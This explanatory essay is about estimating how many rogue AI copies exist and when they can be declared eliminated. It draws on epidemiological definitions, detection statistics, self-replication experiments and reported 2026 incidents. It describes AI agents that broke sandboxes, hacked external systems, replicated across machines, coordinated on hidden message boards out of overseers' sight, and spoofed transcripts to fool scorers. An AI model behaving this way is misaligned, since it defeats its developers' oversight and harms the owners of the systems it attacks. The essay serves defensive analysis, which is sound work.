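# Counting hidden rogue AI and certifying that it is gone

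## What would be counted, and what "gone" would mean

A rogue AI is an AI system running without the permission or control of the people responsible for it. Its core is a model, which is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that any large enough computer can load and run. The file is easy to copy. If AI systems copied themselves onto unsupervised machines, people would need to work out how many copies there were and how to confirm, after a clean-up, that none remained.

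Researchers in other fields already try to count hidden things or establish that they are gone. Security researchers estimate the size of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Statisticians estimate how many slavery victims no authority has identified, and ornithologists argue over whether a bird last seen decades ago is extinct. The World Health Organization certifies that a disease is gone, and weapons inspectors have tried to certify that arsenals are gone. All of this work depends on defining what counts as one unit of the hidden thing and what would qualify as none, and neither is obvious for rogue AI.

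### Breaking in, breaking out, full escape, infiltration

In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026), and "rogue AI" became a phrase in ordinary news. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that people were calling rogue AI. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system, which human hackers do every day. Breaking out is when an AI gets past the limits of the environment its operators put it in, often a sandbox (a test environment closed off from the outside). In October, Sourbut described the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

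Breaking into a system and breaking out of a test environment can happen separately. The OpenAI models did both. They used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to reach the internet, and then broke into a company. Anthropic's models broke into real systems but did not have to break out first. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the prompt told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

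An agent that has broken out of a sandbox may still be running on its developer's hardware, in which case the developer can end the job. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, is organized around the abilities an AI system would need to operate without its developer: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, replicating onto other computers, and persisting there for long periods. A system that had managed all four would have fully escaped. Counting becomes really difficult if its copies also replace the ones that defenders shut down, forming a self-sustaining population.

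Insider infiltration would happen on approved machines. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting access that others have given them, and extends the idea to AI systems. An AI insider would have permission to run, but control over it would have failed. A search for unapproved machines would therefore find no insiders, however many there were.

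The incidents reported since Sourbut wrote are further break-ins and escape attempts. In mid-October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that models OpenAI had asked to look up public data instead forged access tokens and took non-public records from live systems. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), he described an internal model that built its own network packets after its approved route to the network failed, and probed Amazon's cloud services for a way onto the internet. No public report of a full escape seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but that may change. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic research, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating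 across cheap household devices.

Headlines are a poor guide to which of these has happened. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorted the year's coverage into models that exploited weak containment, a misconfigured evaluation, a problem of trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled study, which was not an incident. Someone counting "escapes" from the news would get four, but none of them was a full escape.

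The definition of a rogue AI depends on permission and control, not motive, so a copy on a stranger's server counts whether it schemed to get there or followed a badly written instruction. Some people object to the word "rogue". A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said that the agents in the Anthropic case were doing exactly what humans had told them to do. This is a fair point about blame, but it matters less for counting.

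### Copies, instances and hosts

A count of rogue AIs has to specify whether it counts copies, instances or hosts. A copy is a stored set of model weights, an instance is a running process that uses such weights, and a host is a machine that stores a copy or runs an instance. These three numbers are usually close for a simple computer virus, so people can talk loosely of "infections", but they can differ widely for large models.

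Suppose investigators know everything about a small outbreak. A rented server holds one full set of weights and runs six instances from it. Four office computers, each too small on its own, hold a quarter of a second set each and together run one instance. A backup machine holds a third set and runs nothing.

| | Copies | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Four office computers | 1 | 1 | 4 |
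| Backup machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 6 |

There are three rogue AIs if we count copies, seven if we count instances and six if we count hosts, and each answer is correct. The choice matters once somebody acts. If defenders seize the rented server, the number of instances falls from seven to one, but the number of hosts only falls from six to five. If they then unplug a single office computer, the last instance stops and no rogue AI is running anywhere, but the backup machine still holds a complete set of weights from which it could be restarted. The number of instances is the closest measure of what rogue AI can do today, the copies determine whether it can come back, and the hosts are the machines a clean-up crew has to visit.

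A count of copies could include many legitimate files and miss some hosts the AI is using. Zhou and Freeman note that a self-spreading model could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. If the weights are public, many people may hold them legitimately, and most of the copies counted would be unrelated to the rogue AI. A host might also temporarily hold only a short script for downloading the weights, so a count of copies would miss it.

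Weights alone also don't identify an agent. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that Irregular, a security lab, had seen an agent change its own underlying model. An agent is a model together with the instructions, memory and tools around it, so it could continue the same project after switching to different weights. If all the agents being counted did this, investigators searching for the old file's fingerprint would see their count fall to zero even though the number of agents had not changed.

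A usable count therefore needs a clearly defined unit, set of models or agents, and period. The period matters because more machines will have hosted a copy at some time than host one now.

### Control, elimination, eradication and extinction

Disease specialists have argued over what "gone" means for more than a century. In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases drew up a hierarchy of terms, which Dowdle set out in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. The right-hand column applies each term to rogue AI.

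| Term | Meaning for disease | Dowdle's example | Counterpart for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts hold disease at a locally acceptable level and must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Instances or incidents stay under an agreed figure while removal goes on |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the illness in a defined area; efforts must continue | Neonatal tetanus | No harmful acts by rogue AI in a country or network, though copies may remain |
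| Elimination of infection | No new infections with a specific agent in a defined area; efforts must continue | Measles, polio | No rogue instances in a country or network, with a continued guard against new arrivals |
| Eradication | Permanent worldwide zero for a specific agent; efforts can stop | Smallpox | No rogue instance of a named model anywhere, and no further need to search |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in the laboratory | None | No copy of the weights anywhere, the developer's archive included |

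Under these definitions, eradication applies to "a specific agent". People have eradicated smallpox but not infectious disease as a whole, and in the same way nobody could eradicate rogue AI as a category while people keep building new models. A declaration of eradication could cover at most a named model or a named line of agents. For rogue AI as a whole, the only possible goals are control and regional elimination.

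The other phrase, that intervention measures "are no longer needed" after eradication, sets a much harder test than zero running instances. Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease is eradicable: an effective way to interrupt transmission, practical diagnostic tools, and the absence of any reservoir outside humans in which the agent could survive. For rogue AI, stored weights are a reservoir. Eradication is at least conceivable for a closed model if investigators have traced each stray copy. If anyone can download the model, defenders would have to keep watching even after bringing rogue instances to zero, so the result would be elimination rather than eradication, however wide the area.

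Public health specialists disagree about these terms. A working group at a later conference in Atlanta suggested that specialists consider dropping "elimination", partly because of loose uses such as "elimination of the disease as a public health problem"; CDC, the US public health agency, published the group's view. The group preferred numerically defined degrees of control, and it allowed "eradication" to mean absence from a defined area. The Carter Center, a charity that runs disease programmes, gives an example of the loose use, in which leprosy counts as eliminated below one case per 10,000 people. In that sense, a politician could announce the "elimination" of rogue AI with thousands of instances still running. Dowdle's definitions are safer to borrow because they distinguish zero in one place from zero everywhere.

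### What finding nothing is worth

Apart from control, each of these terms involves a zero, and searchers never observe that zero directly. They observe that they found nothing. Suppose N members of a population remain, and a search detects each of them independently with probability p, the detection probability. Each stays hidden with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and N = 10:

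0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If a search has a 20% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of a hundred copies is about two in ten billion. The chance that it misses a single remaining copy is 80%. Finding nothing is therefore excellent evidence against a large population but very weak evidence against a single surviving copy. Searchers would need 14 independent searches of that quality to push the chance of missing a single copy below 5%.

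Growth makes a hidden population easier to detect. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator on household devices might double in a matter of days. A single copy that doubled every five days would number 64 after a month, and the chance that a search this good would miss all 64 is 0.8^64, or less than one in a million. Finding nothing for a month or two would therefore all but rule out a spreading population, but it would not rule out dormant copies. A file on a disconnected drive sends no traffic, so for a search that listens for traffic, p is zero and the chance of finding nothing is 1 for any N.

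The assumption of independence also matters a great deal, because copies of one model are likely to share whatever hides them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the hiding method defeats the detector completely, then the chance that the detector finds nothing is at least one in ten, whether ten copies remain or ten million.

Inspectors who check a sample of machines need a related result. Say they examine n machines at random and find nothing. The largest infected share q that would still give them a 5% chance of such luck solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so q comes out close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, commended this "rule of three" to surgeons with a clean record so far, for n above 30; they took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. For 3,000 clean machines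 the upper 95% limit is:

3/3,000 = 0.1%

A limit of 0.1% still allows a million infected machines out of a billion. The limit also assumes that inspectors never miss an infection. If they miss half of the infections on the machines they inspect, the limit doubles. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule can also overstate the risk, because it is pessimistic by design, and that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Adding up the worst case for each of twenty countries gives a total that would require bad luck in all twenty at once.

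Neither formula yields the figure that a government would want, the probability that rogue AI is still there. That takes Bayes' rule, and with it a prior: the probability π that the population was present before the search began. Let S be the surveillance sensitivity, the chance that the search finds at least one member if the population is there. (Under the simple model above, S is 1 − (1 − p)^N.) After silence, the probability of presence is π(1 − S) / [π(1 − S) + (1 − π)]. With π = 0.5 and S = 0.9:

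0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

Somebody who began at π = 0.9 would end at 0.47 after the same search with the same result. A prior that claims to know nothing would not avoid this problem, because *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice. It argues that it is better to be candid than conservative. For rogue AI, candour would mean stating what investigators know about how the outbreak began and how many copies they have already accounted for. A developer and a regulator might start with very different priors, and a search that found nothing would not be enough to make them agree.

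All of this assumes that a detection is real. Dowdle asks for diagnostic tools that rarely raise a false alarm (specificity) and rarely miss a case (sensitivity). Specificity matters more as cases become rarer. Suppose a scan of a million machines catches 99% of rogue hosts and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. If 100,000 machines are rogue, the scan produces 99,000 true alarms and 900 false ones, and defenders can more or less act on each. If ten are rogue, it produces about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. A second test would help if it fails for different reasons, but a legitimate user of the same public model might well trigger both.

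After the last rogue host is gone, the same scan still raises about 1,000 false alarms each time it runs. "None found" can then mean only that people investigated every alarm and confirmed none. Each real case that a tired analyst dismisses lowers S without anyone noticing.

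## Laboratory replicators and the traces they leave

The detection probability p depends on what a replicating AI system does to the machines and networks it uses. No escape is publicly known, so the best evidence comes from experiments that three research groups published between May and October 2026, in which AI systems copied themselves across machines the researchers controlled. The experiments mainly tested whether replication works, but their results also give some idea of how visible a real population would be.

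### Which machines could host a copy

A large model needs a server with GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether AI agents could take over such servers without human help. The team, from Palisade Research, planted one simple flaw in each target server. A single prompt told the agent to break in and set up a working model there, and a run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. Models with public weights copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The 122B is the model's size: 122 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights.)

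| Model running the attack | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

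Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates, which makes sense for measuring ability because anyone who holds the weights of an open model can train the refusals away. For a population of unmodified models, the last column is the better guide, since a copy that refuses to break into anything adds nothing to the population. On both measures, the rates for Claude and GPT models rose steeply within a year, and the newest of these models in the table dates from March.

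Such copies need GPUs, which limits where they could run. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable ones, and Air and colleagues think that finding servers both reachable and vulnerable would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test this step, because they gave the agents the target's address. The scarcity of suitable servers helps anyone trying to count copies, because there are fewer places to search.

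*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that can spread even where few machines have GPUs. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built it around an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. When the worm captures a machine without a GPU, it installs its own code there, and that code sends its queries to a model running elsewhere. The team released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mixture of servers, office computers and smart devices, each with at least one planted weakness. Only five stood in for machines with GPUs. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations.

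This design does not fit neatly into the definitions of copy, instance and host. A captured smart device holds no weights and runs no model, so it is not strictly a host, yet it attacks its neighbours like any other part of the worm. Investigators who searched only for weights could miss up to 28 of the 33 machines, but they would find the most important ones, because the rest cannot plan an attack without querying a GPU machine.

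Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, tried much cheaper hardware. They split a 26B version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, across 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each. The boxes cost about $55 apiece (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to the Anthropic paper as cited in Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day from one copy running as one instance on 15 hosts. A 9B model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried.

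Running on household devices is easier than spreading across them. In a separate test, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, Nolan reports. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which fit on cheap hardware, could not yet spread because they managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together.

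Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thought even this was too generous. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were explicitly told to spread, and the team had left access to the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. By Saxton's account, they call the results an upper bound because the test left a debugging port without a password, and they write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the tests removed some security steps.

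Kurtzer is right that the experiment doesn't show that a replicator could survive on the open internet. His point about instructions matters less here, since a criminal could give the same instructions and the copies would still need counting. The open port matters more, because real passwords would reduce the number of devices a replicator could get into. Nobody knows by how much, and security on cheap devices can be very poor. Tom's Hardware reported in *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes* that the boxes then served as a botnet.

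### How fast a population would grow

The Palisade copies were the quickest. In the longest demonstration, Air and colleagues gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy attacked one in Finland, and the copy there attacked one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human involvement. The team estimates that a single replication takes 30 to 60 minutes.

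It would be a mistake to read a population's growth rate off that figure. A population that doubled every hour would pass eight billion copies in 33 hours, far more than there are servers to run them. Long before then, the supply of vulnerable GPU machines would set the pace. Failures would slow things down too. When the team ran chains with Qwen3.5-122B in a more controlled setting, the success rates at the three successive steps were 19%, 9% and 6%, again leaving out refusals. If each copy had only one try, a full chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts:

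0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

A real replicator would presumably keep trying, so it would leave a trail of failed attempts for each new copy. A defender can detect a failed break-in as well as a successful one.

The Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half of its network, mainly because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues found that growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so it is poorly described by a single doubling time, which would be about 30 hours for the four doublings from one machine to 16. Their timings may also be too short, because they ran several experiments at once by serving the model from a shared pool of GPUs instead of making the worm set up its own. When they tested that setup step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

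Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices, but this is only an estimate because no small model completed the whole cycle in their tests. The doubling time could also change as a population ages. Small models did better at the setup task when earlier copies had written them notes. Nolan reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A doubling time measured early in an outbreak might therefore be too long for later generations.

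A search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence that no copies exist if the population would have grown exponentially rather than linearly. With the five-day doubling time assumed earlier, a search with a 20% chance of finding each copy would almost certainly find at least one after a month. If the population instead gained one copy every five days, there would be only seven by then, and the same search would miss all of them about one time in five.

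### Would anyone notice?

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats an objection to the Palisade result by Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, who said that moving such large models would create conspicuous traffic. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had the same doubt about monitored company networks. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 GB. Sending them would fill a one-gigabit-per-second office connection for 16 minutes, or a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second for 13 hours.

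Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle. They say defenders could look for large transfers, unusual GPU load, new model-serving processes and network scanning, but that none of these has a fixed pattern. The agents used several tools to move the weights and configured each new machine differently. In some runs the agent decided, unprompted, to download the weights from Hugging Face, which would look much like a developer fetching a public model. They also cite a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant of ten days for the median organisation to detect an intruder.

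The disagreement is partly about what kind of network is involved. O'Reilly's objection is strong for an ordinary office, where nobody has a reason to move 119 GB of weights. It is much weaker for a company that works with AI, where people move models and start GPU servers all the time, and the machines that can run a large model tend to belong to such companies. GPU load may be the better sign there, because GPUs are expensive and somebody usually wants to use them. The two GPUs that Qwen3.5-122B needs rent for $5–8 an hour together, so a stolen pair would cost its owner well over $100 a day.

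The Toronto worm left plenty of other evidence. It connected on unusual ports, added its own login keys to captured machines and reused the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so they warn against relying on these signs. A later worm could clean the logs or imitate normal traffic. Neither team installed intrusion detection on its targets, so the experiments do not show how often defenders would find such evidence and cannot supply a value for p.

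Counting the worm's infections took some care even on a laboratory network of 33 machines that the researchers fully controlled. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers could not trust its logs. They probed each machine independently and reported the infections that appeared in both the logs and the probes. Surviving copies could also reinfect a cleaned machine, so someone counting carelessly would count the same machine twice.

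Household devices would be much harder to search. Saxton installed a 1-billion-parameter Google model on the small computer that runs the lights in his house. The file was 768 MB, less than a hundredth the size of Palisade's, and his 20-megabit home connection could send it in about five minutes. The model never used more than about 1.3 GB of memory. The board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees but kept doing its normal job, so a householder would have had little reason to suspect anything.

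That model was nowhere near capable of replicating. Given a list of three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Saxton also had a 4B version ready, but it needed about 3.6 GB of memory and the board had only 3 GB free. At the moment, the models that can spread are too large to sit unnoticed on a household device, and they leave obvious traces. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on their tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. If they are right, large transfers and GPU load will stop being reliable signs of a replicator.

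Some replicators would still leave traces in network traffic. A model split over several boxes has to pass intermediate results between them for every token, and if the boxes are in different homes, that traffic crosses the internet. To spread, a replicator of any size also has to look for new machines and try to get into them, which sends traffic to devices that other people own and may be monitoring. A small copy that fits on one device and has stopped trying to spread would produce neither kind of traffic.

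## OpenAI's rogue agents of 2026, counted from inside and outside

OpenAI's agents of 2026 should have been much easier to count than a model hidden in somebody's television box, because they ran on OpenAI's own computers, which recorded what they did. OpenAI could also end any run, so the agents were not a self-sustaining population. Even so, investigators with access to the records had to go back to them twice before they trusted their count, and researchers without access could count only the traces the agents left.

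### Counting from OpenAI's records

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give a way in, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents all fetched software from the same internal server, Artifactory, where any agent could create folders. On 8 July they began to leave each other messages in the folder names.

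Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

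OpenAI counted agents by searching its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location on the server. Each transcript records the actions and reasoning of one agent run, so this is a count of instances. OpenAI found 1,196 transcripts that contained the location, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Such a search would also pick up agents that read the board without writing on it.

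The figure of 700 is less certain. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and mark agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly acted to support the attack, such as by looking for exposed passwords. Some of these agents may have joined in only briefly, and Wijk and colleagues give no error rate for this step. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attackers. The investigators never caught it lying about them but admit they might not have noticed.

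On the first visit, the investigators had far fewer transcripts. OpenAI initially gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. These roughly 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, were less than a quarter of the roughly 1,300 they eventually read. OpenAI had not offered the set as a count of the agents, but the original plan was for a single two-day visit, so the investigation could have ended with only these transcripts.

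To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random on their second visit and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then ran the wider search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators matched 99 to an agent in the larger set, 93 of them to the exact command that had posted the message.

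One miss in 100 puts the upper 95% limit on the missing share of messages at about 4.7%. But an agent that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to be sampled as an agent that wrote one. The sample is therefore good evidence that the investigators had nearly all the activity, but weaker evidence that they had nearly all the agents.

The count also covers only one board and less than a week. Some agents had used an older board on the same server, and others shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through Artifactory in the period. Agents had begun leaving notes for each other earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first such note to 12 May.

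Agents that cheated alone were not counted either. The part of the server that held the board also contained nearly 19 million entries that were not messages. Based on a sample, Wijk and colleagues believe over 90% of these came from attempts to cheat on security tasks. Nobody has published how many agents produced these entries.

### Falsified transcripts

Some of the records were false. The agents wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they worked out how to fake the transcripts. In the most advanced version, an agent broke out of its container (the closed-off part of the machine where it ran) and replaced part of the system that carried out its commands, so that the transcript would show one command while the machine ran another.

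In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that prints the word REAL and then waits. But the recorded output is SPOOFTEST, and it came back immediately, because the machine never ran the command. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since their search missed some spoofing they already knew about, including some by the agent that founded the board.

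The spoofing that the investigators found barely affects the figure of 1,200. It consisted of small, obvious tests, which changed the record of what an agent did but left the transcript in place to be counted. The figure of 700 is more vulnerable to spoofing because it depends on what the agents appear to have done. An agent that successfully hid its part in the attack would be missing from the 700 but still counted in the 1,200. The investigators saw no sign of this, but they might not have detected a very good forgery.

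The message board had a similar weakness. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the server and could have edited or deleted entries. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed much, because they had little reason to.

Investigators would have a much harder time counting rogue AIs outside their developer's control. OpenAI's transcripts were hard to falsify because most of the recording happened out of the agents' reach. A rogue AI that controlled the machine it ran on could alter any record kept there, so investigators would have to rely on records kept by other people.

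### Sightings from outside

Several such records exist for OpenAI's agents. The largest comes from urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address for a user and reports what it finds. An agent that could not open a website directly could have urlquery.net open it instead. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The team, led from the research group Transluce, grades its evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

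The firmer evidence begins on 6 March 2026, when an agent tried to fetch Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first made an ordinary request, then tried a website that turns pages into plain text. When both failed, it wrote a small program into a web address. From mid-April, the same technique appears in thousands of scans. Many targeted the same data sources as a swarm of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged, and the number of scans fell sharply on the same day as the swarm's other activity. The attribution to OpenAI rests on these similarities in target, method and timing.

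That puts the start of the activity at least two months before any incident then known. Cable and colleagues are less sure about the November 2025 scans, which were bursts of requests for theme-park and Thai government figures. These requests were simpler, so they could more easily have come from something else.

Cable and colleagues found three attempts in the log to hack public data providers, none of which seems to have succeeded. They directly link two of them, against the website Data USA and an Australian government health agency, to the known swarm. They don't directly link the third, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

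The known swarm had come to light on 4 September through a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents working on timed web look-up tasks. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they found a way to edit the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 edits, perhaps because the 18,000 posts include some on other wikis.

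OpenAI first said it could not meaningfully comment because it had not seen the study before publication, as quoted in Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). It later confirmed the agents were its own. Von Arx and colleagues believe OpenAI had known since June, because visits from its internet addresses began on 21 June and the agents abruptly stopped the next day.

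A week after the wiki report, three of its four authors published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), which attributes hundreds of malicious packages to OpenAI's agents. The packages were uploaded on 11 May to RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software packages. Many had "oai" in the name, the author field or a fake email address. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) puts more weight on how the packages behaved. They fetched similar material to the wiki agents, using similar tricks.

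RubyGems' security team spotted the packages on the first day and paused new sign-ups, but nobody publicly linked the attack to AI agents until four months later. An estimate of detection probability needs to separate detecting an attack from recognising that an AI carried it out. If defenders block an intruder without recognising it as an AI, it doesn't get included in a count of rogue AI.

People kept finding more sites and messages once they knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding new sites within hours of the wiki report, and Fortune reported 12 additional websites within five days. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* adds about 1,000 messages that agents had written into web addresses on four other services. Those services store nothing, and Zenity Labs found the messages only because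 certain search engines had indexed the addresses. It suspects the links came from other message boards that nobody has found yet.

Later discoveries have not settled how many agents there were. Cable and colleagues found similar scans from as recently as 16 September. The October report describes much the same behaviour, with OpenAI models forging access tokens while looking up public data.

### Why the sightings do not add up to a population

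It is tempting to combine all these records into one estimate, but they count different things.

| Record | One entry is | Entries | Clue to which agent made it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main message board | A message | About 63,000 | Name, checked against transcripts | 8–13 July 2026 |
| German wiki and related sites | An edit | About 18,000 | Self-given name | Mainly 24 May–22 June 2026 |
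| urlquery.net | A scan | About 30,000 | Target, method and time | November 2025–September 2026 |
| RubyGems | A software package | Hundreds | Account, possibly one of many | Mainly 11 May 2026 |
| Messages found by Zenity Labs | A web address | About 1,000 | Label for each message | 10 May–20 July 2026 |

Each entry is an action, and an agent can act once or thousands of times. On OpenAI's board, 1,200 agents wrote about 63,000 messages, or roughly 53 each. On the wiki, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the posts appeared under 3,700 self-given names, which is about five posts per name. These two rates lead to very different estimates for urlquery.net:

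30,000 / 53 ≈ 570 agents

30,000 / 5 = 6,000 agents

Neither rate has any special claim to be right for urlquery.net, and the estimates also assume that all 30,000 scans came from agents.

Counting names is not a reliable way to count agents either. The investigators inside OpenAI found that a name usually belonged to one agent, but they had to check the transcripts to establish this. At first they had mistaken "PHASEONE", part of the name of two leading agents, for a stage in a project. After one agent posted as another by mistake, some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, but only 19 had published a key by the end of 13 July.

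Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same check on the wiki. The 3,700 names might belong to fewer agents that changed names, or to more agents that happened to choose the same ones. Internet addresses do not help much, because about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud. At RubyGems, agents got around the email check to open many accounts, so counting accounts could easily overstate the number of agents.

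Statisticians can estimate the size of a hidden population from how much several lists of its members overlap, but only if they can recognise the same individual on two lists. Zenity Labs found no name in common between its messages and the wiki, but the names usually belonged to single messages rather than to agents, so the same agent could appear in both records without anyone knowing. If each name had identified an agent, the lack of overlap would have suggested a very large population, with only a small part of it in each record.

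The agents also were not all active at the same time. Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers were probably separate swarms. The wiki agents had nearly all stopped by 22 June, more than two weeks before the main message board appeared. Even a perfect list of the agents in every record would count all those active at some point over ten months, which could be many times the number running on any one day.

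The records are also less independent than they look. The agents left traces in separate places, but researchers recognised many of them because they resembled the wiki swarm. Cable and colleagues compared targets and methods, and Zenity Labs searched for services that the wiki agents had used or seemed likely to have used. That is a sensible way to find more of a known swarm, but it would tend to miss agents doing different work or from another developer.

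OpenAI is in a much better position to solve the matching problem. If it has kept the transcripts from the spring, it could search them for the wiki edits, the scans and the packages, much as it did for the message board, and see which runs appeared in more than one place. It has not published such a count. Copies on strangers' machines would leave no central set of transcripts to search.

### Trying to stop them

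OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour several times before it stopped them. A team saw message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI then took it offline and replaced it with one that contained none of the old messages.

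The agents built a new board two days after the replacement. OpenAI notes that their model was trained while agents had an earlier board to use. This may explain why they built the new one so quickly, and if so, deleting every message could not have removed the habit.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the server, and used them to regain administrator access. The new agents needed neither the original weights nor the original runs, and a search for running agents would have missed the files they used.

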